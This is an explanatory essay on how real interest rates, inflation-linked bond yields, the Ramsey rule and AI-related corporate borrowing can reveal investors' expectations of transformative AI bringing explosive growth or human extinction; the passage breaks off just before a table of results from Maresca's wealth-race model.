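# What interest rates and other economic indicators reveal about the expected impact of transformative AI

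## Real interest rates and transformative AI: the basic terms

A government bond is a loan to a state. The return that lenders accept on it depends partly on what they expect to happen before repayment, including how fast prices will rise, how fast incomes will grow, and whether humanity will survive. Since 2023 a small group of economists has used this fact to study what investors expect of artificial intelligence. If enough investors believed that AI would soon multiply economic growth or end human life, returns on long-dated government bonds should already look unusual. Many other factors also affect bond prices, so anyone who wants to infer beliefs about AI from them must first separate out those factors.

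The debate began in January 2023, when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site. People who expect powerful AI to make them much richer soon, or to kill them, have little reason to save, so either expectation should raise interest rates. Because rates were low, the three concluded that investors either did not expect such AI for decades or were making an enormous mistake. Their *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) is the academic version of the post, last revised in June 2026.

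### What counts as transformative

Chow and colleagues took the term "transformative AI" from Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who used it in 2016 for AI that changes the course of human history at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. That definition is too vague to test against market data, so they split it into two cases. In the first, AI pushes the growth of world output above 30% a year, a threshold from Tom Davidson's 2021 work on "explosive growth". In the second, AI causes human extinction. They treat the 30% as a rough marker, not a prediction. In a Mercatus Center podcast interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin explained that it represents a tenfold speed-up in growth, comparable to the change from before the Industrial Revolution to after it.

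It helps to see how far this lies from an ordinary technology boom. American growth runs at 2% or 3% a year, and in the late 1990s it got up to about 4%. Halperin thinks that 5% would be astounding. Simple compounding gives the following:

| Yearly growth | Size of the economy after ten years (today = 1) | Years needed to double |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 | 35 |
| 4% | 1.5 | 18 |
| 5% | 1.6 | 14 |
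| 30% | 13.8 | under 3 |

Halperin doubts that interest rates could reveal a boom that adds a point or two to growth, though such a boom would still be very good news and could make AI companies a great deal of money. Long-term rates have risen by roughly three to four percentage points since the depths of the pandemic, which Halperin thinks is most likely due to monetary policy and the fight against inflation. Swings of that size can easily hide the effect of growth at 5% instead of 2% or 3%, while growth of 10% or 30% would be much easier to detect. The bond market is therefore much better at ruling an extreme scenario in or out than at detecting a moderate boom.

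The definition also concerns AI's effect on the economy rather than its capabilities. An AI system might match people at every mental task and still fall short of 30% growth because factories, laws or the electricity supply limited growth. Chow and colleagues consider defining transformative AI by the tasks it can perform and decide that the choice hardly matters, since a system that could do all cognitive work would plausibly speed up growth enormously. Readers who doubt that step have reason to keep the two definitions separate, because a bond's value depends only on the economic result.

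Andrews and Farboodi (2026) use a looser definition in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, which studies how bond yields move around the release of new AI models. They define transformative AI as any AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards, whether through consumption or through the risk of extinction, and they don't specify a growth rate. Investors could therefore take transformative AI seriously in this sense while expecting growth far below 30%, which explains some of the apparent conflict between results in this literature.

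### From a bond's price to a real yield

An ordinary bond pays fixed sums on fixed dates. Its yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until maturity, when the last payment is made. Because the payments are fixed, a buyer who pays less earns a higher return, so price and yield move in opposite directions. The price changes can be large. *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction* (Richter, 2026) describes a 30-year US government bond (a "Treasury") that investors bought in August 2020 at a yield of 1.406%. By July 2026, when new 30-year bonds yielded about 5%, it traded at around 48 cents on the dollar.

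That 5% is a nominal yield, a return in dollars. Savers care about what those dollars will buy, so the argument about AI concerns the real interest rate, which is the return on lending minus expected inflation. No market quotes expected inflation directly, and Chow and colleagues complain in their post that most research on real rates relies on statistical guesses at it. They prefer to use the yield on an inflation-linked bond, which is already a real rate.

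The United States calls its inflation-indexed bonds Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, or TIPS. If a TIPS has a principal of $1,000 and a fixed interest rate of 2.375%, a 3% rise in consumer prices increases the principal to $1,030 and a year's interest from $23.75 to $24.46. At maturity the government repays the adjusted or the original principal, whichever is greater, according to the notes to FRED's *10-Year 0-1/8% Treasury Inflation-Indexed Note, Due 7/15/2026*. Because the yield at which a TIPS trades excludes the inflation adjustment, it is a market measure of the real interest rate.

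TIPS protect their holders from inflation, but they lose value when real yields rise, as other long bonds do. The figures above are for a 30-year TIPS that the Treasury first sold in February 2026 at a real yield of 2.473%. According to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026), the Treasury sold more of the same bond in August at a yield half a percentage point higher, for a little over 88 per 100 of principal before the inflation adjustment. The February price works out at about 98, so the rise in real yield cost the first buyers about a tenth of their money in six months.

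The gap between the yields of an ordinary bond and a TIPS of the same maturity is called breakeven inflation. Richter's figures for mid-July 2026 were 5.06% for the ordinary 30-year bond and 2.91% for the TIPS, a gap of 2.15%. If consumer prices rise by an average of 2.15% a year, the two investments earn the same. If inflation averages 3.5%, the TIPS returns 6.41% a year, while the ordinary bond still returns 5.06%. If it averages 1%, the TIPS returns only 3.91%. An investor who expects inflation above 2.15% has reason to buy TIPS, and one who expects less has reason to buy the ordinary bond. Their trades keep the gap somewhere near the inflation that investors as a group expect.

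When rates move, comparing the two yields shows how much of the change is in the real yield, which is the part relevant to theories about growth or extinction. On 19 November 2026 the ordinary 30-year bond yielded 5.42% and the 30-year TIPS 3.27%, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), a market report on the German site aktiencheck.de. The gap was 2.15 points, the same as in July, so practically all of the rise since then had come from the real yield.

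TIPS yields are an imperfect measure of real interest rates. Richter puts the TIPS market at $2.16 trillion, under 7% of marketable US government debt, and buyers may want a somewhat higher yield because TIPS are harder to sell. The Federal Reserve also still owned more than a sixth of them in July 2026. Richter attributes the 30-year real yield of −0.6% at the end of 2021 to the Fed's purchases during the pandemic, which would mean the yield had little to do with investors' views of the next thirty years. Chow and colleagues acknowledge such distortions and use the raw yields anyway. That seems reasonable for judging whether markets expect 30% growth, because a distortion of about a percentage point would not hide so large an effect, but it is a real weakness when looking for smaller effects.

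### What a thirty-year yield contains

A bond's yield reflects expectations only up to its maturity. U.S. Treasury's *Daily Treasury Rates* (2026) lists nominal yields for maturities from one month to 30 years, and real yields for 5, 7, 10, 20 and 30 years. A 30-year yield is roughly an average of expected rates over the whole period, so a change that investors expect only towards the end still affects it, but is diluted. If they were sure of real rates of 3% for twenty years and then 15% for ten, the 30-year real yield would be about 7%. Yields at two maturities also imply an average rate for the years between them. The 10-year TIPS yielded 2.88% on that November day and the 30-year 3.27%, which implies an average of about 3.5% for years 11 to 30. Economists call this a forward rate and use it to study particular periods in the future.

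An investor with a thirty-year horizon can buy a 30-year bond or lend for a few months at a time, renewing the loan at the current short-term rate. Buyers of the long bond risk a loss like that of the August 2020 buyers if rates rise and they need to sell. Investors usually want extra yield for taking that risk, called the term premium. *US-Staatsanleihen* (2026), another aktiencheck.de report, lists the usual reasons for the premium: inflation risk, interest rate risk, and the growing supply of government debt. A long yield is therefore the average short-term rate that investors expect over the bond's life, plus the term premium.

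Central banks raise and lower short-term interest rates to fight inflation and recessions, but these changes are temporary. The short-term real rate that remains once temporary shocks have faded is called the neutral rate, written r* and pronounced "r-star". Rachel (2025) warns that the term has several meanings, depending on the horizon, on whether the loan is safe or risky, and on whether it refers to a country or the world. In the argument about AI, it means the safe, long-run rate, usually for the United States. Most of a thirty-year bond's life lies beyond the current business cycle, so the average short-term real rate that investors expect over that life should be close to their estimate of the neutral rate. If they came to expect permanently much faster growth, standard theory predicts that most of the effect would be on that estimate.

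The November yields of 5.42% and 3.27% are market figures. The two versions of the split below them are invented to illustrate how the components fit together.

| Part of the 30-year nominal yield (percentage points) | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected inflation | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Expected average real short rate | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Term premium for inflation risk | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Term premium for changes in real rates | 1.27 | 0.27 |
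| **Nominal yield** | **5.42** | **5.42** |

Both versions reproduce the observed prices exactly, since the first and third rows add up to the breakeven rate of 2.15% and the second and fourth add up to the TIPS yield of 3.27%. But in version A, investors expect fairly ordinary real rates and want substantial compensation for risk, perhaps because government borrowing worries them. In version B, they expect real rates of 3% for a generation, which fits much better with a belief in faster growth.

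Choosing between versions A and B requires a model. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, use four, all built on daily TIPS prices. Each model estimates the path of real short rates that investors expect and removes the term premium, and two also remove the extra yield on bonds that are hard to sell. The neutral rate is then measured as the average expected real short rate over the period from five to ten years ahead. The four estimates mostly rise and fall together, but their levels differ by about a percentage point, which is as large as the gap between versions A and B.

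### Why government bonds and not AI shares

Shares in AI companies look like the more obvious place to search for beliefs about AI. Their trouble is that too many beliefs go into the price at once. Andrews and Farboodi set out the difference with a little algebra. Write $M$ for the discount factor, what investors pay today for one unit of spending at a future date (it varies with how the future turns out: an extra unit is worth more if people are poor then). A bond that pays one unit for certain after $h$ years has the price

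$$V = E[M],$$

where $E$ means the average over everything investors think may happen, and its yield is

$$y = V^{-1/h} - 1.$$

The price of a promise to deliver a fixed amount of goods depends only on the discount factor $M$. At a real yield of 3.27%, a promise of one dollar's worth of goods in thirty years costs about 38 cents today. At 10%, it would cost less than 6 cents. A share pays an uncertain amount $Y$, and its price is $E[M \times Y]$. That price may rise because investors expect larger payments or because they discount the same payments less heavily, and the price alone is not enough to tell which.

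The effects of higher profits and a higher discount rate on share prices can even cancel out. A claim that pays $100 in ten years is worth about $74 today at a yearly discount rate of 3%. If AI doubles the payment to $200 but raises the discount rate to 11%, the claim is worth about $70, slightly less than before. Chow and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that faster growth may raise or lower share prices. Extinction would certainly lower them, since nobody would be left to collect dividends. Share prices are therefore a poor guide to the combined chance of faster growth and extinction, whereas the prospect of either should raise real yields.

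A company can prosper when the economy does not. Shares in a chipmaker or an AI laboratory may rise sharply because investors think it will take business from its rivals, and Andrews and Farboodi distinguish such hopes of profit from a belief in widespread prosperity. Treasuries, which they describe as "not directly connected to AI", pay the same whichever laboratory wins. When yields shift on AI news, the news has therefore probably changed what investors think about the economy at large, or about their own survival.

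The link between real interest rates and AI is indirect, because many other things also move the price of a government bond. Tipswatch attributes the rise in real yields during 2026 mostly to the inflation shock of the war in Iran, and secondarily to the growing borrowing needs of governments and companies. Some of that corporate borrowing pays for AI data centres.

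## Why expected growth or extinction would raise real interest rates

The claim that AI should already affect bond yields depends on how much less people save when they expect to become much richer or to die soon. Economists have a standard formula for how strongly these expectations affect the real interest rate, and it takes a few steps to derive.

### One household's choice

Suppose a household spends $c_0$ this year and expects to spend $c_1$ next year. The more it spends in a year, the less it gains from one more dollar that year. Economists usually set the value of an extra unit of spending at $c^{-\gamma}$, where $c$ is the year's spending and γ (gamma) determines how fast the value falls as spending rises. If γ is 1, a household that spends twice as much gets half as much from an extra dollar. If γ is 2, it gets a quarter as much. Because extra spending is worth less when they already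 spend a lot, people prefer to spread their spending over time, which is called consumption smoothing. γ also measures how much people dislike risk, so it is usually called risk aversion.

Suppose the household spends one unit less today and lends it for a year at a real interest rate $r$. The sacrifice costs it $c_0^{-\gamma}$. With continuous compounding, which keeps the algebra short, the loan returns $e^{r}$ units next year, each worth $c_1^{-\gamma}$. The household also cares a little less about next year than about this one, so it multiplies the gain by $e^{-\rho}$, where ρ (rho) is its impatience. As long as the gain exceeds the cost, it does better by saving more. Saving more lowers today's spending and raises next year's, until the two sides are equal:

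$$c_0^{-\gamma} = e^{-\rho}\,e^{r}\,c_1^{-\gamma}.$$

Write $g$ for the log growth of spending, $\ln(c_1/c_0)$. Taking logs of both sides gives

$$r = \rho + \gamma g.$$

Economists call this the Ramsey rule, after the mathematician Frank Ramsey.

A single household can adjust its spending to a given interest rate, but a whole economy can't, because it can only produce so much this year. If every household learns that it will be rich in ten years and tries to sell its bonds to spend the money now, there are no buyers at the old price. Bond prices fall, and yields rise, until households want to spend no more than the economy can supply.

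With ρ at 1%, and log rates converted back into ordinary yearly ones, the rule gives these real interest rates:

| Expected yearly growth in spending | Real rate if γ = 1 | Real rate if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| 5% | 6.1% | 11.4% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| 30% | 31.3% | 70.7% |

Chow and colleagues use the 31% in the bottom row to show what transformative AI would do to interest rates. Real rates in their data have never gone above 5%.

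The rule is better at predicting changes than levels. If growth is 1.8% and γ is 1, it gives a real rate of 2.8%, but the American 30-year real yield was 1.6% when Chow and colleagues did this calculation at the end of 2022. They attribute the gap to the model's simplicity and note that economists have long known about it. The gap is wider with γ at 2, since the rule then gives over 5% for ordinary growth.

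Economists also disagree about γ. According to Chow and colleagues, they usually assume values that correspond to a γ between 0.5 and 5. At 10% growth, a γ of 0.5 gives a real rate of about 6%, and a γ of 5 gives about 63%. So a rise of three percentage points in the real rate could mean three extra points of expected growth if γ is 1, or just over half a point if γ is 5. In more elaborate models with separate parameters for dislike of risk and the wish to smooth spending, the effect of growth on rates depends on the second.

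The rule applies to each future year separately, so yields should move long before any boom. Suppose everyone were certain that spending would grow by 2% a year for twenty years and then by 30% a year for ten. With γ at 1, the 10-year real yield would be 3% today and the 30-year real yield 11.7%, even though nothing unusual would happen for two decades. A gradual boom and a sudden one would have the same effect on a bond's yield if people expected to be equally rich when the bond matured.

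The relationship can look quite different over a year or two. When a central bank raises its interest rate, prices and wages adjust slowly, so the real rate also rises and people cut their spending at once. High real rates then coincide with a weak economy. Chow and colleagues therefore apply the rule only to long-term rates, since prices and wages have time to adjust over longer periods.

Real households also differ from one another, and many can't borrow. Chow and colleagues review several families of models that allow for this, including models with income risks that people can't insure against and models with overlapping young and old generations. Uninsurable risk makes people save more, which lowers the interest rate at any given growth rate. In the simplest of these models, an extra percentage point of growth still raises the rate by as much as it would without that risk. If income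 risk changes as the economy grows, the size of the effect is harder to determine, but the rate still rises.

### What uncertainty does

So far the household has known its future spending. Now let log growth be uncertain and follow a normal distribution with average $g$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The household compares today's sacrifice with the average value of next year's gain. For a normal distribution, the average of $e^{-\gamma x}$ is $e^{-\gamma g + \frac{1}{2}\gamma^2\sigma^2}$, and the rule becomes

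$$r = \rho + \gamma g - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2\sigma^2.$$

Uncertainty lowers the rate because a bad outcome raises the value of an extra dollar by more than an equally large good outcome reduces it. With γ at 1, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to a household if its spending halves and half as much if its spending doubles. If the two outcomes are equally likely, a safe dollar is worth on average 1.25 times what it would be if spending were certain to stay the same. The household therefore saves more, which economists call precautionary saving.

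The uncertainty term is normally tiny. If the standard deviation of yearly growth is 2 percentage points and γ is 2, it lowers the interest rate by 0.08 points. With AI it could be much larger. If average log growth is 10% and γ is 2, the rule gives a log rate of 21% with no uncertainty, 19% with a standard deviation of 10 points, 13% with 20 points, and 3% with 30 points. That last rate is lower than the 5% the rule gives when growth is certain to be 2%.

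In that last case, with average growth of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, the chance that spending falls is more than one in three. Chow and colleagues show that if news raises spending in some possible futures and lowers it in none, the interest rate has to rise, however uncertain the outcome. Uncertainty about how good AI will be can weaken the effect of faster growth, but rates can fall only if people think AI could leave them poorer.

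The uncertainty term also grows with the length of the loan if people are unsure about the long-run growth rate, because surprises in single years partly cancel out over three decades while an error about the permanent growth rate accumulates. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, investors don't know how much AI will change long-run growth, and that uncertainty lowers the yield in proportion to the number of years over which AI affects growth. With γ at 2 and a standard deviation of 2 points in the permanent growth rate, it lowers a one-year rate by 0.08 points and a thirty-year yield by 2.4 points, if the effect starts immediately. This uncertainty therefore has the most effect on long bonds, which are the natural place to look for beliefs about AI.

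### Adding the risk of extinction

Let δ (delta) be the yearly risk that humanity dies out. Next year's spending is worth something to the household only if there is a next year, so it multiplies the gain from lending by the chance of survival, $e^{-\delta}$. The full rule is then

$$r = \rho + \delta + \gamma g - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2\sigma^2.$$

Each percentage point of yearly extinction risk adds one point to the real rate, whatever the value of γ. Lenders want compensation for this risk because extinction is like a default in which they recover nothing. Chow and colleagues give an extreme example in their post. If there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead next year, someone who borrows $10 and promises to repay $20 expects to repay $10, so borrowing stops being attractive at a real interest rate of 100%.

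Expecting a war or a depression, unlike expecting extinction, can lower interest rates, because people who live through such a disaster are poor and badly need the money they saved.

Expected growth and extinction risk therefore both raise the real rate, and the rate alone can't show which is responsible. With 2% growth and γ at 2, the rate is 5%. If it rises to 9%, investors may now expect 4% growth. They may instead believe that humanity faces a 4% risk of extinction every year, which would leave it about a 30% chance of surviving three decades. Any mix of the two that adds four points to the rate would also explain the rise.

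AI could also make people so rich that extra wealth is worth nothing to them, which would affect bond prices in the same way as extinction. At 30% growth, people would be about 2,600 times richer after thirty years. With γ at 1, an extra unit of goods would then be worth 1/2,600 of what it is worth today. Andrews and Farboodi consider the limiting case, in which AI leads to an economy where everyone can have whatever they want. Extra spending is then worth nothing, and so is a bond. Their model contains a date after which financial assets no longer matter to anyone, either because everyone is dead or because everyone has enough. A bond's price depends only on the probability that this date comes before the bond matures. An investor certain of either outcome in 2040 would pay nothing for a bond due in 2050.

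Chow and colleagues calculated that expecting extinction raises real interest rates only slightly more than expecting fast but limited growth. They assumed that transformative AI has a given chance of arriving each year and brings either 30% annual growth or extinction. When they raised the share of cases ending in extinction from zero to 100%, the predicted 30-year real rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. The rates are close because 30% growth would make future money almost worthless to people within a decade or two, and extinction would make it entirely worthless. Distinguishing between the two expectations requires other evidence, such as share prices or the relative prices of Treasuries and TIPS.

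### What people would accept for faster growth

The two outcomes could hardly be more different for the people involved, and a model of the choice between them shows where bond yields and human welfare come apart. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In the simplest model in Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, society decides for how many years, $T$, to use a powerful AI. Spending per person grows to $c_0e^{gT}$, and the chance that humanity survives falls to $e^{-\delta T}$. Another year of use is worth the risk as long as

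$$\delta \times v(c) \le g,$$

where $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life divided by a year's spending. In the United States a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and spending per person is about $40,000, so $v$ is about 6. A 1% risk of extinction is then acceptable only if it buys at least 6% growth.

As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more of their spending, and at some point they should stop. How soon depends very heavily on γ. Jones assumes that AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, so that it pays to continue until $v$ reaches 10:

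| γ | Years of use | Spending per person, as a multiple of today's | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With γ at 1, $v$ rises with the logarithm of spending, so raising it from 6 to 10 takes a 55-fold increase in spending. With γ at 2, $v$ rises linearly, so a 57% increase is enough. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the best choice is not to use the AI at all, whatever γ is. Jones says the risk figures are invented for illustration.

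Jones doesn't model a bond market, but the rule above applies to the same scenario. While the AI is running, 10% growth, a 1% extinction risk and 1% impatience give a log real rate of 12% if γ is 1 and 22% if γ is 2. So the people most reluctant to gamble on AI would also be those whose saving responded most strongly to the growth they expected from it. In both cases, the reason is that more money adds less and less to an already comfortable life.

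Extinction risk also matters much more, relative to growth, for welfare than for real yields. By Jones's measure, six points of growth make up for one point of extinction risk. In the formula for the real rate, one point of extinction risk has the same effect as one point of growth when γ is 1, and as half a point when γ is 2. A rise in real yields after AI news would therefore not show whether investors thought the news was good.

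Jones also considers a "singularity", in which spending becomes infinite at once in return for a single gamble with human survival. With γ at 2, people should accept a 4.9% risk of extinction to get 10% growth, and only 7.1% to get infinite spending, because the extra money is worth so little. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more. If AI also halved the yearly death rate, from 1% to 0.5%, people should accept a 29% risk to get 10% growth. Jones explains that death rates and extinction risk are "in the same units". A person's chance of living another $T$ years is $e^{-(\delta+m)T}$, where $\delta$ is the extinction risk and $m$ is the ordinary risk of dying, so it depends only on the sum of the two.

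If people saved only for their own old age, an AI that cut their yearly risk of dying by half a percentage point would lower the real interest rate by about the same amount, because they would have more years to save for. This reduction would be small compared with the increase from 10% growth.

### Would people who expected extinction really save less?

The growth half of the argument is familiar, since people do borrow against higher future incomes. Critics have found the extinction half harder to believe. One objection applies the card-game idea of "playing to your outs", which means that a losing player should play as though the one card that can still save the game is about to turn up. If everyone dies, it makes no difference what anyone did with their savings, so a sensible person would plan for the case in which humanity survives, where spending the savings would be a mistake.

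Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world will end tomorrow, and someone offers a homeowner $1 million today for a $1.5 million holiday home, to be handed over the day after tomorrow. On average, the homeowner gives up $750,000 for $1 million, an apparent profit of $250,000. But the million is useless if the world ends, and the homeowner loses half a million if it doesn't, so most people would surely refuse.

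A homeowner would be right to refuse to move a million dollars of spending into a single day, because nobody can get much enjoyment out of that much money so quickly. With more time, refusing makes less sense. Money that people spend before a possible extinction benefits them whether or not it happens, while money they save benefits them only if it doesn't. This differs from a card game, where only the final result counts. The interest rate also depends on the last dollar that people save or spend, and a homeowner who refuses to move a whole million may still be willing to move a smaller sum.

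A better version of the objection is that the gain from adjusting is small. Suppose someone has $5 million and plans to spend $100,000 a year for fifty years, then learns that there is a 50% chance that everyone will die in five years. With γ at 1 and an interest rate of zero, the best plan is to spend about $182,000 a year for five years and $91,000 a year after that. This is a big change in behaviour, but by the person's own preferences it is worth only about as much as spending 3% more every year. Plenty of people wouldn't bother, especially if borrowing or selling investments cost them something.

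The effect on prices should still be large if people acted on their beliefs. If the whole economy had to keep spending the same amount each year, bonds maturing after the fifth year would have to lose half their value before people were willing to hold them, which would add about 2.3 percentage points to a 30-year yield. The actual effect would depend on how many people adjusted their spending and how much money they had. Professional investors can't be relied on to move prices for everyone else, because a bet on extinction pays off, if at all, when the winnings are about to become useless. This seems to be the weakest part of the argument about extinction. Chow and colleagues allow for households that never look ahead, and reply that rates will still move if investors foresee what is coming, but that is a big assumption in the case of extinction.

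Some people would spend their money on trying to prevent the catastrophe rather than on enjoying themselves. Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists who expect powerful AI soon should borrow now to pay for AI safety work. Both kinds of spending affect interest rates in about the same way, because money spent on research this year is no more available for lending than money spent on holidays.

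Chow and colleagues searched for studies of real interest rates and existential risk and found practically none, so they rely on studies of people whose own life expectancy changed. When a new AIDS treatment reached different parts of Malawi at different times, people who could now expect to live longer saved more and spent more on education. In another experiment there, people who had been too pessimistic about their life expectancy invested more in farming and livestock after learning what it really was. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about sixty years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college than those who learn later. A few papers also find that Americans who thought nuclear war more likely during the Cold War saved less, but Chow and colleagues consider that evidence very limited.

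This evidence supports the idea that people who expect a shorter life invest less in their future. It doesn't measure interest rates, though, and some of it is about education, which can't be left to heirs as money can. Someone with Huntington's might skip college and leave the money to their children, so less schooling doesn't necessarily mean less saving. Extinction would kill the children too, so a parent who expects it has no such reason to save. If anything, extinction risk should therefore reduce saving by more than a similar risk to one's own life alone.

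### Whether growth makes extra money less valuable

Faster growth raises interest rates only if it makes an extra dollar in the future less valuable. Nicholas Decker questions whether it would in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. He objects that economic growth "is not really one thing", since some of it consists of more of the same goods and some of better or entirely new ones. Television sets, for example, have become both cheaper and much better. If AI mainly improved what money can buy, Decker argues, a future dollar would be worth more than a dollar today, so people would save more and interest rates might fall as powerful AI approached.

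Better quality alone makes a future dollar more valuable only if γ is below 1. Suppose every product becomes twice as good at the same price and people value quality and quantity alike, so that one good television is worth two bad ones. A dollar then buys twice as much, but people are also twice as well off and need the extra less. With γ at 1 these effects cancel out. With γ at 2 a dollar is worth half as much as before, and people save less, as the Ramsey rule implies. Decker's conclusion therefore requires either an unusually low γ or new goods that meet needs money couldn't meet before.

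New goods of that kind exist, and Chow and colleagues now accept that a steady supply of them could stop growth from raising rates. The same would be true if people cared only about how their spending compared with everyone else's. In both cases, the prospect of extinction would still raise rates. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* replies that new goods have so far slowed the decline in the value of extra money without stopping it. Most investors who expected AI to make them rich would presumably expect this to continue, so low rates would still be evidence that few investors expect such wealth. Another commenter thinks longer lives might be the exception, since extra decades of life are far better than anything people can buy now. That would depend on how much the extra years cost and how much people valued them so far in advance.

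Cowen disagrees with Decker about which way real rates will move and expects them to rise for a considerable time. Cowen's main reason is that an AI boom would need enormous amounts of capital, and the Ramsey rule, which starts from a household's spending, leaves out how much companies want to borrow.

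## How demand for AI investment pushes interest rates up

A company that builds a data centre pays for the land, the chips and the power supply long before it earns the money back. The money comes from people who would otherwise have spent it or lent it to someone else. When many companies want to build at once, they bid against one another for the same savings, and interest rates rise until savers supply more or other borrowers drop out.

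### Why a building boom is enough

Companies invest when they expect a project to earn more than the cost of borrowing. Suppose AI makes many data centres look likely to earn 12% a year after wear and tear, while companies can borrow at 6%. All of them are worth building, but there aren't enough savings to fund them on top of other investment. Suppose, for illustration, that companies want to invest an extra 2% of national income, and that each percentage point rise in the real interest rate leads households to save another 0.5% of national income and other borrowers to cut their investment by 1.5%. The rate then has to rise by one point, and three quarters of the money for the data centres comes from lower investment in houses, offices and factories.

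AI investment may have crowded out other investment in the United States in 2025. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), private investment grew at an annual rate of 7.1% in the first quarter and 4.4% in the second, with spending on information technology contributing 7.6 and 4.5 percentage points. All other private investment combined shrank slightly, with declines in both housing and commercial buildings. Housebuilding also faces other problems, so these figures don't prove that AI crowded it out.

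Firms can expect a 12% return on AI investment without anyone expecting 30% economic growth, because the return can come from taking customers from a rival or automating a modest amount of office work. A high interest rate is therefore weaker evidence that people expect transformative AI than the Ramsey rule alone would suggest.

The rule still holds during a building boom, because households have to be willing to put off some spending. If the extra investment cuts this year's consumer spending by 2%, spending must grow 0.4 percentage points a year faster to return to its old path in five years. With γ at 1, real rates are 0.4 points higher for those five years. That adds less than 0.1 points to a 30-year yield, so by this route a short boom can raise short-term rates much more than long-term ones.

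Long yields can rise by more if the boom lasts for decades, or if it raises the term premium. The term premium can rise because investors who already own many long-term bonds want a higher return for holding more. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that AI bonds were having about the same effect as an increase of more than 10% in the supply of long-term Treasuries, according to Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh* (2026). A rise of this kind comes from the added supply of bonds, so it isn't evidence of how rich people expect to be in 2050.

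### How much AI companies are borrowing

Until 2026, the companies that run the largest data centres, known as hyperscalers, paid for most of their building out of profits. By mid-August that year, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025, according to *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026). By 4 November, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had raised more than $370 billion, according to *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high* (Reuters, 2026). That was about a fifth of all the bonds that American companies with good credit ratings had sold so far that year.

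The totals depend heavily on what they include. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) collects several estimates, and the table lists them with the two above.

| What the figure covers | 2026 total | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies | almost $220bn | mid-August | Robertson |
| Bonds of the five largest hyperscalers | $371bn | 4 November | Reuters |
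| The same five companies, another estimate | $228bn to $296bn | 28 November | EconoTimes |
| All AI-related debt, market estimate | $599bn | 28 November | EconoTimes |
| Debt for advanced computing, Federal Reserve measure | over $680bn | October | EconoTimes |

The second and third rows cover the same companies but differ by at least $75 billion, so none of these figures is very reliable to the nearest $50 billion, though the direction is clear enough. The Federal Reserve's measure, which includes some privately sold bonds, was $130 billion for all of 2023.

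Alphabet's spending and debt both rose quickly in 2026. *Alphabet Anleihe* (2026), a report on aktiencheck.de, puts its capital spending at $132 billion in the first nine months of the year, about twice as much as a year earlier. Its long-term debt rose from $46.5 billion at the end of 2025 to $125.1 billion in September. In late November it borrowed another 6 billion Canadian dollars, some of it due in 2066.

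Robertson puts the American budget deficit at $1.9 trillion, or about 6% of national income. On the Federal Reserve's measure, AI borrowing in the first ten months of the year was already more than a third the size of that deficit. Governments still borrow more, and Robertson's article also attributes higher yields partly to expected rate rises by central banks, strong growth and the end of central banks' bond purchases.

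Bond issuance also understates the demand for capital. A company that pays for a data centre from its own cash is using money it could have kept in Treasuries or returned to shareholders, who might have lent it to someone else. Total investment is therefore more relevant to interest rates than bond issuance. Asia Business Daily put the big technology companies' investment plans for 2026 at over $700 billion, and Reuters columnist Mike Dolan cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of $7.6 trillion over five years.

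Lenders are charging AI companies more interest than other companies. In September, AI-related borrowers paid about 115 basis points more than the US government, while companies with good credit ratings paid 78 more on average, according to *Tech-Anleihen* (2026), also on aktiencheck.de. The cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default reached a record 325 basis points in October, Reuters reported. These margins come on top of Treasury yields and don't explain why Treasury yields are high. They do show that lenders worry about being repaid, which would matter little to someone who expected AI to make money almost worthless.

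### The race to own wealth before AI arrives

Companies have wanted capital because it earns a profit. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) describes another reason to want it. If AI one day does all the work, the money now paid as wages will go to whoever controls the AI, probably people who are already rich. Households that expect this have a reason to build up wealth beforehand.

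In Maresca's model, all households start out with the same wealth and the same beliefs. Each year there is some chance that transformative AI arrives. When it does, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% a year to 30%, and AI takes over all human labour. The total amount of labour stays the same, and household $i$ receives the share

$$l_i = \frac{(k_i/K)^{\lambda}}{\int (k_j/K)^{\lambda}\,dj},$$

where $k_i$ is the capital it owns on the day of arrival, $K$ is the average, and λ (lambda) sets how much wealth matters. If λ is 0, everyone gets an equal share and nothing is gained by being rich. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour. Higher values bring the model closer to winner-takes-all.

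For the chance of arrival Maresca uses two forecasts, one by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, and one from the forecasting site Metaculus, which puts more weight on the next few years. With γ at 1, the model gives these interest rates in the first year:

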